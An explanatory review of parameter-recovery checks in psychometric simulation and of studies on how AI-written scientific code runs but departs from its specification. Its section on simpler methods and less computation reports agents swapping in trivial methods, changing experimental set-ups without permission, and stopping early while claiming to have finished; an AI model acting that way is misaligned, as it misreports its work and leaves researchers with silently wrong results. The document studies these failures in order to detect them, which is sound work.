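# Parameter-recovery checks of AI-written scientific code

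## What is a parameter-recovery check?

A parameter-recovery check tests a statistical method, or the software that carries it out, on artificial data. The researcher chooses values for the quantities the analysis is supposed to estimate, generates data from those values by computer, runs the analysis on the data, and checks whether the estimates are close to the chosen values. Psychometricians, who measure abilities and attitudes with tests and questionnaires, have used the procedure for decades to judge their estimation methods. Now that language models write simulation and analysis code for researchers, researchers could also use it to find out whether that code does what they asked for.

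The simplest useful example has one test question. Suppose an average test taker answers it correctly with probability P = 1/(1 + exp(b)), where b is the question's difficulty. A researcher sets b to 0.5, which makes P about 0.378. The program simulates 1,000 average test takers, and in one run 390 of them answer correctly. Solving the formula for b gives an estimate of ln(610/390), or 0.45. With 1,000 people, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.065, so a miss of 0.05 is within normal sampling error and the check passes. Now suppose the simulation used exp(−b) by mistake. The program would still run without an error message, but about 620 people would answer correctly and the estimate would be near −0.5. Chance could not explain a miss that large, so the check would fail.

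The generator is the part of the code that draws artificial data, and the estimator is the part that computes parameter values from data. The true values are the parameter values the researcher fixed in the generator. The specification is the written statement of what the code must do: the model, the parameter values, the estimation method, the conditions and the summaries. A silent deviation is a departure from the specification in code that runs without error and looks plausible, such as the misplaced minus sign.

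### The two-parameter logistic model

Real tests have many questions, and the people who take them differ. Item response theory (IRT) is the family of models that psychometricians use to link the two; an "item" is a test question. One of its standard members, the two-parameter logistic model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates people just above that difficulty from people just below. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. If an item has b = 0.5 and a = 1.5, a person at θ = 1.5 succeeds 82 percent of the time and a person at θ = −0.5 only 18 percent. If a is 0.5 instead, the same two people succeed 62 and 38 percent of the time, so an examiner learns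 much less about a person's ability from a right answer. The one-question case above is this formula with θ = 0 and a = 1. Setting a to 1 for every item gives the simpler Rasch model, and adding a floor for lucky guesses gives the three-parameter model.

The generator computes P for each person on each item, draws a random number between 0 and 1, and records a correct answer if P is larger. The estimator normally gets only the resulting table of ones and zeros, from which it has to estimate the difficulties, discriminations and abilities. It also needs a convention for the scale, because adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Harwell, Stone and colleagues therefore told researchers, in *Monte Carlo Studies in Item Response Theory* (1996), to put the estimates on the scale of the true values before comparing them, because a sound estimate can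 otherwise look biased.

Even the model's name doesn't specify whether its formula includes a scaling constant. Harwell and colleagues multiply the discrimination parameter, a, by a constant D, usually 1.7, which brings the logistic curve close to the normal curve used in earlier models. *Conducting Simulation Studies in Psychometrics* (Feinberg and Rubright, 2016) omits D. Both practices are common, but if the generator includes D and the estimator omits it, every estimated discrimination will be about 1.7 times too large.

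### From one item to a simulation study

One data set is weak evidence of how a method behaves in general, so psychometricians repeat the check under varied conditions. In an early example, *Recovery of two- and three-parameter logistic item characteristic curves*, Hulin, Lissak and Drasgow (1982) found that 30 items and 500 examinees seemed adequate for some purposes under the two-parameter model, but highly accurate estimation under the three-parameter model seemed to require 60 items and 1,000 examinees.

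Harwell and colleagues broke such a study into eight steps. Feinberg and Rubright restate them and work through an invented case, in which a testing company wants to shorten a 300-item certification exam because candidates feel rushed:

1. Specify the research question. How much accuracy does the exam lose as it gets shorter?
2. Set out the conditions: 300, 270, 240 and 210 items.
3. Choose an experimental design. Only test length varies, and each condition has 1,500 simulated examinees.
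4. Generate data from the Rasch model. Abilities come from a normal distribution, N(1.6, 0.5), and stay the same throughout. Difficulties come from N(0.4, 0.8), with a fresh draw each time.
5. Estimate the parameters, here only the abilities, with the difficulties held at their true values.
6. Compare true and estimated values, including who passes and who fails.
7. Repeat the procedure, here 250 times. Each round of generating and analysing data is a replication.
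8. Analyse the results. Going from 300 items to 210 raised the share of examinees who passed wrongly from 1.9 to 2.3 percent, and the share who failed wrongly from 3.0 to 3.7 percent.

Step 4 alone can go wrong in several ways without causing an error. Code that drew new abilities in every replication would run just as smoothly but would test something slightly different. In the notation N(1.6, 0.5), 0.5 could be a standard deviation or a variance. The usual mathematical notation gives the variance, but the normal random number function in the statistics package Stata takes the standard deviation. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, say they have seen this difference "trip up several good programmers".

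The same three statisticians proposed a scheme for planning and reporting simulation studies that has spread well beyond medical statistics, where it began. Its name, ADEMP, stands for aims, data-generating mechanisms, estimands, methods and performance measures. An estimand is the quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. For a small study of the two-parameter model, the plan might read like this:

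| Part of ADEMP | What it covers | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | What the study should find out | Whether the estimator returns the true item parameters |
| Data-generating mechanism | How random numbers become a data set | Two-parameter model without D; 1,000 abilities from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1; 20 items with listed values of a and b |
| Estimands | The quantities to estimate | a and b for each item |
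| Methods | The analyses to run | Maximum likelihood, with the ability scale fixed at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| Performance measures | The summaries of success | Bias, RMSE and coverage for each parameter over 500 replications |

A plan this detailed can serve as a specification, since a reader can check the code against each entry. Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, turned ADEMP into a template that researchers can fill in and register before they run anything. The scheme does not guarantee precision, though. When the team used its headings to review 100 published simulation studies, they found the estimands or other targets missing or unclear in 20 of them, so a person or AI writing code from those descriptions would have had to guess the targets.

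### Measuring recovery

Write b for the true value, b̂ᵣ for the estimate in replication r, and R for the number of replications. Three summaries do most of the work:

bias = (1/R) Σ (b̂ᵣ − b)

RMSE = √[ (1/R) Σ (b̂ᵣ − b)² ]

coverage = the share of the R confidence intervals that contain b

Bias is the average error, and it shows whether estimates are systematically high or low. The root mean square error (RMSE) measures the typical size of an error regardless of sign, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel as they do in the bias. Its square equals the squared bias plus the variance of the estimates. Coverage is the share of the program's intervals that contain the true value, and it tests whether the reported uncertainty is accurate. For 95 percent intervals, it should be about 95 percent. Coverage drops when the intervals are too narrow, or when bias shifts intervals of the right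 width away from the true value.

Many studies also report the correlation between true and estimated values. This is a weak measure of recovery because, as Harwell and colleagues point out, a high correlation does not guarantee that the two sets of values are close. In the example of the mismatched constant D, if every estimated discrimination is exactly 1.7 times its true value, the correlation is still 1.

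All of these summaries are themselves estimates, because they rest on a finite number of random data sets. Run the study again with different random numbers and they will shift a little. This chance variation is the Monte Carlo error, and for a mean, and therefore for bias, its standard error is

Monte Carlo standard error = s / √R

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates across replications. For coverage it is √[C(1 − C)/R], with C the coverage. In the one-question case s is about 0.065, so 400 replications bring the standard error of the bias down to roughly 0.003. A bias of 0.02, which no single run could reveal, would then stand six standard errors from zero.

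A researcher can also use the formula to work out how many replications to run. In an example from Feinberg and Rubright, where the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.35, it takes 50 replications to bring the Monte Carlo standard error down to 0.05 and 4,901 to bring it down to 0.005. Morris and colleagues calculate that estimating a coverage of 95 percent with a standard error of half a percentage point takes 1,900 replications.

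Without this calculation, someone may look for a bug that does not exist. *How to check a simulation study* (White, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial run in which a method that should have been unbiased showed a bias of −0.094. The run had only 100 replications and the Monte Carlo standard error was 0.049, so the result was compatible with no bias.

Published formulas for the RMSE also differ slightly. Feinberg and Rubright divide by R − 1, while the formula above divides by R, as does the one Morris and colleagues give for the mean squared error. At 250 replications, the choice changes the RMSE by 0.2 percent, which is too little to affect anyone's conclusions. But the results of two correct programs can differ in the third decimal place, and giving the formula in the specification avoids a dispute over which program is wrong.

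None of these measures sets a cutoff between recovered and not recovered. Astronomers need such a cutoff when they add artificial planet signals to real starlight and count how many their software finds. In *Exoplanet transit search at the detection limit* (2026), a planet counts as recovered if its period comes back within 1 percent of the true one and the timing of its transits within half a day. *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV* (2020) reports that the software of the Kepler space telescope recovered 45,281 of 146,295 planets, or 31 percent. The researchers had deliberately made many of the signals too faint to detect, to map where detection fades out, so the low rate does not necessarily mean that the software performed poorly.

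### Testing the method or testing the code

Simulation studies of this kind are common in the methods literature. Feinberg and Rubright sampled a random fifth of the articles published in two leading measurement journals between 2008 and 2012, and found that 27 of the 45 used simulation. Nine of the 27 used fewer than 500 replications, and another six did not replicate their simulations at all. One research team stopped at 30 because each replication took more than a day to compute. Morris and colleagues found that 199 of the 264 articles in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine* included a simulation study. They read 100 of these closely, and 93 did not mention Monte Carlo standard errors. Siepe and colleagues more recently reviewed simulation studies published in three psychology journals in 2021 and 2022, and found a median of 900 replications. The code was unavailable to readers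 for 64 percent of the studies.

That last figure matters because every conclusion of a simulation study depends on its code. Feinberg and Rubright warn that "an erroneous keystroke or two" can make the results worthless, and Morris and colleagues cite a case in which correcting a single line changed the results completely. Yet studies have often published little evidence that their code was right. Among 26 parameter-estimation studies that Harwell and colleagues examined, eight relied on home-made programs and gave no evidence that the programs were adequate. Feinberg and Rubright advise comparing the data with the output of independently written code or with known results, or, perhaps more feasibly, having a colleague read through the code.

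In a simulation study, researchers trust the code and use it to test the method. Hulin and colleagues saw less accurate estimates from small samples under the three-parameter model and concluded that the model needs more examinees. That conclusion holds only if their program computed what they believed it computed. A code check can use the same steps and arithmetic, but here the researcher already has good reason to trust the method, so a failure to recover the true values points to the code. Someone who has just received a program from a language model to fit the two-parameter model by maximum likelihood is in this situation, because the method has been studied for decades and the program is untested.

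The reversed use is not new. Morris and colleagues say that one important role of simulation is to verify that code is correct. Harwell and colleagues had earlier suggested a version without randomness. The tester gives an estimation program answers whose proportions correct fall exactly on the model's curve, and the program should return the exact item parameters. In the one-question case, the tester enters a success rate of 37.754 percent and expects 0.500 back. Both versions are known-answer tests, meaning that the tester knows the correct result beforehand.

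Cognitive scientists who fit models of learning to people's choices routinely run parameter-recovery checks. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* describes an artificial learner with a learning rate of 0.2 and a second parameter, set to 3, that governs how consistently it picks the better option. Fitting the model to the learner's choices should give estimates close to those two numbers. When it doesn't, Wilson and Collins (2019) write in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, either the code has a bug, which in their experience is "fairly likely", or the experiment yields too little data to determine the parameters.

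Trusting the method is reasonable only in settings where it is known to work, and even standard methods don't work everywhere. Logistic regression, one of the most widely used techniques in medical statistics, is biased in small samples, so a correct program will miss the true values there. White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the setting carefully. Before running a full study, as one stage in a longer series of checks, they generate a single very large data set (100,000 simulated people in their example), fit the same model that produced it, and see whether the confidence intervals contain the true values. With that much data, small-sample bias nearly vanishes and the intervals become narrow, so an estimate that is still far from its true value suggests an error in the code.

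## How does AI-written code depart from its specification and still run?

A crash alerts the researcher to a problem, and a language model can often use the error message to fix it. Code that runs but departs from its specification produces no error message. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026), a test of AI-written solvers for quantum problems, reports that weaker models failed mostly because their code did not run or misused a software library. The results suggest that as models improve, the main difficulty becomes code that runs but is scientifically incorrect.

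Such deviations have several causes. The table gives an invented example of each from a simulation study of the two-parameter logistic model.

| Cause | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Wrong term or coefficient | The specification leaves out the constant D, but the generator includes it |
| Simpler method than requested | The specification asks for maximum likelihood, but the code computes difficulties directly from the proportion of correct answers |
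| Cut in data or computation | The specification asks for 500 replications, but the code runs 50 to save time |
| Commitment lost over a long session | The researcher decides early on to keep the same abilities in every replication, but a later rewrite draws new ones |
| Gap in the request | The request describes abilities as N(0, 0.5), and the model guesses whether 0.5 is a standard deviation or a variance |

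The causes can overlap. For instance, a coefficient may be wrong because the request never stated it. The code then departs from what the researcher meant, though not from the written request.

### Wrong terms and coefficients

The most detailed count of these errors comes from physics. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models 220 written requests for simulations and checked which equations the resulting code contained. The set of requests is called MooseBench, after MOOSE, an open-source program that engineers use to simulate processes such as heat flow, fluids in porous rock and deforming metal. The paper was first published in May 2026, and the figures below come from a later revision.

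A MOOSE user does not write out an equation. The user lists named blocks in an input file, and each block adds a term to the equation that the program solves. For heat spreading through a solid, the equation is

ρc ∂T/∂t − ∇·(k∇T) = q

where T is the temperature, t the time, ρ the density, c the heat capacity, k the conductivity and q the heat supplied from inside. One block supplies the time term, another the conduction term and a third the heat source. Further blocks set the conditions at the edges of the object (boundary conditions) and at the start (initial conditions). If the model forgets the source block, MOOSE solves the equation with q = 0. It gives no warning, because a solid without a heat source is also a legitimate problem.

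Because the blocks correspond to terms, Song and colleagues could check an input without running it. Their verifier is an ordinary program that contains no language model. It works in four steps:

1. Look up each block in a table of mathematical terms, and record the term, the variable it acts on and its coefficient.
2. Do the same for the boundary and initial conditions, and note whether the simulation changes over time. Where a block refers to a material property, follow the reference until it leads to a number.
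3. Remove differences that have no effect on the physics. For example, add up a term that the model split across two blocks, and match variables that have different names.
4. Compare the result, item by item, with the same description of an input that an expert wrote for that request. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million.

Each item ends up satisfied, violated or unresolved. An item is unresolved if, for example, the verifier cannot determine a value or does not recognize the type of block.

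A verifier like this could raise false alarms over harmless differences in wording, or it could miss real changes. The team tested for both by altering the expert inputs. They made 962 rewrites that kept the physics the same, such as renaming a variable or reordering blocks, and the verdict never changed. A plain comparison of blocks and values would have raised a false alarm on 742 of them. They also made 1,313 mutations that changed the physics, such as deleting a term or doubling a coefficient. The verifier accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286 as violations in the right place and marked 9 as unresolved, and the other 18 left no equation to reconstruct. This is good evidence for the kinds of error the team planted, but AI-written inputs may contain others.

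The results for five of the models are below. Inputs that ran but had only unresolved items make up the difference between the columns.

| Model | Inputs that ran, of 220 | Ran but violated the reference | Ran and passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 145 | 59 (41%) | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 112 | 66 (59%) | 33 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 91 | 55 (60%) | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 143 | 97 (68%) | 37 |
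| GPT-6.1 Terra | 133 | 40 (30%) | 75 |

The first three models worked from the request alone. The two newer ones first turned the request into a structured specification, then wrote the input from both. That extra step alone seems to have done little to reduce violations, since GPT-5.4 still had a violation rate of 57 percent when it worked the same way. The team ran the GPT-6 models with reasoning switched off, so their usual error rates may be lower.

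The percentages also depend on what counts as running. Song and colleagues counted an input as running if it finished normally, started solving before the first error, or produced no error within two seconds. Of the first three models' inputs that ran to completion, 39 to 56 percent violated the reference. GPT-6 Sol's 97 faulty inputs are 68 percent of its inputs that ran but 44 percent of all requests.

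Wrong coefficients were the most common fault, appearing in 104 of the 180 faulty inputs from the first three models. A wrong boundary condition appeared in 83 and a wrong, missing or extra term in 30, with some inputs having more than one of these faults. The prompt included instructions to copy every stated value exactly and never to substitute 1.0 or another default.

To find out whether the violations mattered, the team solved the inputs for 98 of the requests and compared the solutions with the experts'. They divided the size of the difference by that of the expert's solution, so an error of 1 means the difference is as large as the expert's solution. Only 120 of the 294 inputs gave a solution that they could compare. Of the 63 with a violation, 56 were off by more than 1 percent, and the median error was 1.93. Of the 48 that passed every check, 6 were off by more than 1 percent, and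 the median error was about 0.00004. Four of those six had errors of 1 to 3 percent. In the other two, both the model and the expert had divided the object too coarsely to capture a thin layer where the solution changes quickly. The verifier also raised a false alarm because it did not recognise the equivalent diffusion equation that a model had used for a problem about an elastic bar.

The comparison tests whether the code sets up the same problem as the expert's input. It cannot show that the expert's input is correct, and the team had to correct 38 terms in 34 of its own references. A pass also does not mean that the numerical solution is accurate, as the two coarse cases show.

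Mistakes with units and sizes turn up in other simulation software too. In *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026) tested eight models on LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. One request was to simulate a piece of niobium hitting a target at 2 kilometres per second. In the simulation's units, this speed is 20, but models frequently entered 2000, a hundred times too fast. Several scripts set the spacing of atoms in a crystal to 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), a generic placeholder, instead of the value for the metal. Of the 80 scripts for the niobium request, only 13 ran and only 1 was fully correct, so most of the failures were visible.

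Holbrook and colleagues also gave two models a tool that checked their scripts for syntax errors and ran the first few steps. Five of the six resulting scripts were fully correct. The sixth contained an extra multiplication that made the simulated system 3.3 times too large in each direction. It passed every automated stage, and only an expert who reviewed the script found the error.

Sometimes the written source is wrong. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes an agent (a language model that writes, runs and revises code on its own) that implemented a physical model from a published paper. That paper omitted the term for defects that disappear over time, and the agent did too. Human reviewers found the omission with the help of extensive testing. Comparing the code with the paper would not have revealed it,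 because the term was missing from both.

### Repairing code against a wrong specification

A researcher who asks a model for a new simulation has no expert version to compare it with, so the verifier has to use a specification that the model extracted from the request. That specification may contain mistakes, which would make the verifier's list of violations less useful to the model for correcting its code.

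Song and colleagues tested how much a verifier's report helps models repair their inputs, compared with self-review. Each model extracted a specification, wrote an input and then had one chance to repair it. In one condition the model checked the input against the request and the specification by itself, and in the other it received the verifier's report. Each input's score, from 0 to 1, was the weighted share of checks against the expert reference that it satisfied. Scores were 0.024 higher with the report than with self-review for both GPT-6 Sol and the small open model Qwen3-32B, but lower for GPT-5.4 (by 0.037), GPT-5.4 mini (0.018) and GPT-6 Luna (0.048).

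A verifier's report can accurately describe a mismatch and still lead a model to break correct code. In a hypothetical case, a request gives a conductivity of 30 and the code uses 30, but the extracted specification lists 3. The verifier reports that it expected 3 and found 30, so the model changes the correct 30 to 3. GPT-5.4 mini's input got worse in 35 cases after the model received the report, and 28 of those followed this pattern. Running the code would not have exposed the problem, since slightly more inputs ran after repair with the report than after self-review.

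The team then corrected the extracted specifications in three steps for the three models that had done worse with the report. The report's advantage over self-review grew at each step, and by the end it was positive for all three, at 0.012 to 0.047. This is strong evidence that the specifications caused the problem, not the verifier. A parameter-recovery check has a similar weakness, because it can still recover the true values when a model misreads the request and writes both the generator and the estimator from that misreading.

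### Simpler methods and less computation

Agents also change an experiment when they cannot easily run it as described. *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that runs out of memory. An agent might shrink the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64, which changes the experiment, instead of processing fewer at a time.

To catch such changes, they built ABE-Ralph, a system that guides an agent through the reproduction of a published machine-learning experiment. It first turns the paper into a list of constraints, such as the required components, the amount of data and the measures of success. Afterwards it compares the results with the published numbers, checks whether the logic of the code and the run logs fit the paper's claims, and compares the structure of the code with that of the original method. Of 30 reproduction runs, 13 passed everything.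 The other 17 had at least one of five kinds of failure:

| Class | What happens | Example | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method integrity collapse | The agent drops the core method and substitutes something trivial | When the text generator of a question-answering system failed, the agent looked up exact matches instead | 5 |
| Silent protocol degradation | The agent changes the set-up without permission | After a failed download, the agent trained a model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version | 6 |
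| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | The code is right, but the experiment is so small that the conclusion reverses | Simple networks beat U-Net, the image-analysis network that should have won | 4 |
| Quantitative key mismatch | The numbers are right but have the wrong labels in the results file | Correct scores triggered false errors because of non-standard names | 2 |
| Incomplete execution | The agent stops early but claims to have finished | The agent tested one of three required configurations | 16 |

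Not all of these are silent deviations. The next program is likely to expose mislabelled results, and an experiment can be too small even if the code follows its specification. Method integrity collapse and silent protocol degradation are the clearest cases of silent deviation, and together they affected at most 11 of the 30 runs. These counts depend on ABE-Ralph's own checks, since a run counts as clean when it passes them.

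Comparing final numbers can miss a shortcut. The lookup in the question-answering system produced scores that matched the published ones, even though the agent had trained nothing. Yu and colleagues also switched off each type of check in turn. The average quality score of the reproductions fell by 0.7 points without the comparison of numbers and by 5.5 points without the check of logic and logs. The score covers general qualities such as completeness, so these drops are only indirect evidence of how many shortcuts each check catches.

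Slow psychometric simulations, like the one that took more than a day per replication, could create the same pressure. An agent with an hour could finish such a study by running fewer replications or using a cruder estimator.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published social science results, and one of them substituted a simpler statistical method. It was reproducing a mediation analysis, which separates the part of a treatment's effect that works through an intermediate variable from the rest. The original R code used two adjusted calculations for this, but the agent subtracted one treatment coefficient from another. The study lists the failure as a mismatch between the published paper and its original code, so the agent may have been filling a gap in the paper's description.

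### Commitments lost over a long session

Researchers often settle the details of a study after coding has begun. In *When the Specification Emerges*, Yan, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured how much this reduces the code's faithfulness to the specification. They broke the methods of 20 machine-learning papers from two 2025 conferences into 371 components, such as a formula or a connection between two parts of a program. For each paper, they prepared about 60 coding requests that revealed the method gradually. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each implemented every paper twice, once from the requests and once with the whole paper available from the start, for a total of 80 runs.

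A language model scored each component from 0 (absent) to 4 (faithful). On a sample of 120 scores, it agreed closely with two human judges. The researchers also measured how much of the code the agent built as separate modules was still used in the final program. They call the loss of faithfulness SLUMP.

| Agent | How it received the method | Mean component score (0 to 4) | Share of module code in use |
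|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Bit by bit | 2.72 | 15% |
| Claude Code | All at once | 3.03 | 30% |
| Codex | Bit by bit | 3.24 | 15% |
| Codex | All at once | 3.25 | 29% |

On a combined measure, Claude Code wrote the better program for 16 of the 20 papers when it received everything at once, and Codex did so for 14. But the component scores, which more directly measure whether the code does what the specification requires, fell noticeably only for Claude Code. Bypassing an earlier module does not make a program wrong if the replacement does the same thing.

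In one example, an agent was asked to build a neural network for large molecules over 97 requests. By request 40, the conversation had settled how each layer should update three quantities, and the agent wrote a module that did so. When it later assembled the final model, it bypassed this module and used code that left out the update of the molecule's coordinates and changed one of the other two updates. When the same agent was given the whole paper at the start, it kept all three.

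The agents wrote tests for their own code, but the share that passed was a poor guide to faithfulness and correlated only weakly with the combined measure. A test that an agent writes to fit its current code can pass even if the code has lost something the user asked for forty requests earlier.

Yan and colleagues then tested a remedy, ProjectGuard, which records design decisions and code structure outside the conversation and gives the agent a relevant summary before each request. Claude Code's mean component score rose to 3.00, recovering 90 percent of the loss, and the number of fully faithful components rose from 118 to 181. So the agent could implement much of what it had been losing when it had an external record of the decisions.

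The study compares finished programs, so it cannot show when in a session a commitment disappeared, and it is only indirect evidence of specification drift. Some of the loss may also come from guessing, because the requests explicitly stated only about two thirds of the components and the agent had to infer most of the others. The checklist also omits most numerical settings, so an agent that changed the sample size or the number of training rounds would usually have lost no points.

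### Gaps that the model fills by guessing

*Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (Hammad and Nojiri, 2026) examines AI-written analyses of particle collisions. Such an analysis reads records of many collisions, called events, keeps those that meet certain criteria, and plots their properties. One request asked for a plot of the mass of the top quark, a heavy particle, between 100 and 250 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass). The range was meant only for the plot, but in 9 of 10 runs a model with 14 billion parameters used it as a criterion and discarded every event outside it, leaving 1,205 events. The tenth run kept 1,777. A model with 32 billion parameters added the unrequested criterion in all ten runs.

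Both models made another mistake in 8 of 10 runs. The request asked for the distance to the closest b jet (a spray of particles from a bottom quark), but the code used the b jet with the most momentum. The request did not define which jets to search, but it did specify "closest", so the ambiguity only partly excuses the mistake.

These results also show why agreement between repeated runs is poor evidence that code is right. Someone who ran the smaller model ten times and trusted the most common answer would have chosen 1,205. In a different analysis, all ten runs ended with the same number of events but computed one of the requested angles incorrectly.

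Hammad and Nojiri then rewrote the top-quark request to define the closest b jet explicitly and make the mass range a real selection criterion. The larger model made neither mistake in ten new runs. This suggests that a clearer request helps with the b jet, but it is weak evidence for the mass range, because the new request asked for what the models had already been doing. The smaller model also avoided both mistakes, but it set a wrong limit for muons in all ten runs and added a different unrequested criterion in three.

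In the workflow's reviewing stage, a language model compared the code with the request. It missed the unrequested mass criterion in all nine runs of the smaller model. The researchers also had a model look for ambiguities in the request before any code was written. Of the 208 issues it raised, 47 concerned choices that were open and 143 concerned choices the request had already settled. The standard throughout was the two physicists' reading of each request. That is a sound basis for calling an unrequested criterion an error, but where a request allows two readings, comparing the code with the physicists' reading can show only that the code did not follow the one they had in mind.

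Experts may leave a choice unspecified because the answer seems obvious to them. The LAMMPS requests, for example, did not specify which of several closely related formats to use for the forces between atoms. Holbrook and colleagues found that nearly a third of the 150 scripts from the older models had errors in this setting, although many of these scripts failed visibly.

*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* gives better evidence, from a controlled experiment, that explicit requests help. Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 participants write and revise Python programs with a language model, and counted failures on hidden tests. A lightly structured specification reduced failures by only 8.7 percent. When participants had to spell out details such as constraints, unusual cases, forbidden behaviour and how to break ties, failures fell by 47.2 percent. Without those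 details, participants overestimated the correctness of their programs by about 23 percentage points. The tasks were general programming exercises, but the hidden tests did not depend on what the participant or the model believed the code should do.

Some guesses make little practical difference. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two agents tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from a published cross-country study. When they had the original code, every run matched exactly. When they worked from a description of the methods, they reliably reached the same substantive conclusions, but some runs gave numbers that differed in the third decimal place, probably because they used a different estimation routine or rounded differently. Such a difference is a silent deviation only if the specification named the routine.

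### Why the rates do not carry over to psychometrics

None of these figures estimates how often AI-written psychometric code is wrong. MOOSE and LAMMPS have specialised input languages, and Holbrook and colleagues attribute some of the errors to a shortage of examples in the models' training data. Psychometricians mostly work in R and other widely used languages, which are far more common in training data, so mistakes could be rarer. Particle physics requests can be ambiguous in ways specific to that field, and the ABE-Ralph runs were constrained by limited computing power, which would not be a problem for a small simulation study. A study of AI-written psychometric simulations, covered later, provides more direct evidence.

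The causes are more likely than the rates to carry over to psychometric code, since a request there can just as easily leave a choice open or change halfway through a session. But the resulting departures from the specification may be harder to find. A MOOSE input lists its equation term by term, which made the verifier possible. An R script can spread the same information over loops, functions and calls to other packages, so a researcher has to read the code closely or test what it does.

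## How much does reading the code catch?

Surface review means judging code by reading it, without checking its results against known answers. A person or a language model can do it, by looking quickly at a script that seems to work or by comparing the code with the specification line by line. If surface review finds nearly every silent deviation, a parameter-recovery check adds little.

### What researchers do in practice

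Many researchers do not report reading the code at all. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts from a survey in the summer of 2025. Each respondent described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they decided whether the output was acceptable. The team could classify 506 of the accounts, and some mentioned more than one check. The most common checks, and a few rarer ones, were:

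| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Inspected a plot | 16.2% |
| Relied on intuition or knowledge of the field | 11.1% |
| Compared the output with a known or earlier result | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Had another person review it | 2.0% |

"Ran the code" means that the respondent executed it and looked for errors, which cannot catch any silent deviation. A few respondents used known-answer tests. One made two small files of mock data with an obvious right answer, and another tried the code on a small data set with a known regression result.

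People checked mathematical and scientific code more thoroughly than bug fixes. Of the 88 people fixing a bug, 31 mentioned only running the code. Of the 59 doing mathematical or scientific computing, 7 mentioned only running the code, and 34 described more than one check. This second group included someone writing an item response theory simulation.

Respondents also rated their confidence in their evaluation of the output. This confidence had almost no correlation with the number of checks they reported (0.05). It correlated more strongly with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and their confidence that they could do the task alone (0.30). So a researcher who feels sure that the code is right has not necessarily checked it more carefully.

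The survey has limits. Respondents may have left out checks they thought too obvious to mention, and nearly all of them worked in the United States, mostly at universities. Only seven named Claude Code, a coding agent, as their main tool. Agents now write much longer programs, which take longer to read. One respondent already said that the more complicated the code gets, "the less I read it".

### An experiment on noticing errors

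Whether people notice a mistake may also depend on the result it produces. Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested this on 1,036 applicants for research positions at the World Bank. The applicants had to analyse data as part of the selection process, and the experiment was built into that task:

1. Applicants read the results of six real trials of teaching programmes. All six had raised test scores, by 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, so most applicants expected a similar effect.
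2. They received data from an invented trial of such a programme in two states. Missing test scores appeared in the data as 99, and the accompanying data dictionary explained this.
3. They estimated the programme's effect in one state and then in the other.

An applicant who removed the 99s would find an effect of about zero in both states. One who treated them as real scores would find a statistically significant effect in each state, about +0.15 in one and −0.16 in the other. Applicants expected a positive effect. Ferman and Finamor randomly chose which state's data each applicant would see first.

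The main analysis covers 788 applicants who had shown that they could run a regression. In the first state, 7.8 percent noticed the mistake when it led to the expected positive effect, compared with 8.8 percent when it led to the negative effect. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.61). It was the only comparison Ferman and Finamor had planned in advance.

Ferman and Finamor later realised that the second state also provided evidence. About 2 percent of applicants who were seeing the negative effect for the first time first noticed the mistake in that state, compared with only 0.5 percent of those who had already seen the effect. Combining both comparisons, an unexpected result raised detection by 1.4 percentage points. That is an 18 percent increase over the 7.8 percent, which Ferman and Finamor describe as almost 20 percent. The p-value is about 0.05, so the evidence for the effect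 is only moderate.

The low detection rate is much better established. More than nine in ten applicants missed the mistake in the first state, whichever result they saw. Applicants with above-average scores on the earlier coding questions noticed it more often than the others (9.6 versus 3.9 percent), but there was no sign that an expected result misled them any less.

If people look harder when a result surprises them, review will be weakest where wrong code gives plausible output, as it often can in simulation studies. A psychometrician expects estimates to become more accurate as the number of examinees grows. They usually will, even if the generator draws abilities with the wrong standard deviation, so the psychometrician has no reason to recheck the code. A recovery check provides a more exact expectation because the tester knows the true values. But even a result with the wrong sign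 prompted few applicants to find the cause, so deciding beforehand how large a miss counts as a failure is safer than relying on someone to be surprised.

The applicants were checking their own work during a job application, and a researcher reviewing an AI model's code might be more suspicious. Their mistake was also hard to see in the code alone, because a regression on all the scores looks normal unless the reader compares it with the data dictionary.

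### AI reviewers and discrepancies between papers and code

Language models can make that kind of comparison without fatigue. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SCICOQA*, tested how well they do it, using published papers as the specification. Their data set contains 81 real discrepancies between a paper and its code. Users of the code reported 37 of them on GitHub, and the other 44 came from published attempts to reproduce a paper. In one case, the paper describes scaling and shifting a network's values by two computed numbers, but the code first maps both numbers into the range from 0 to 1.

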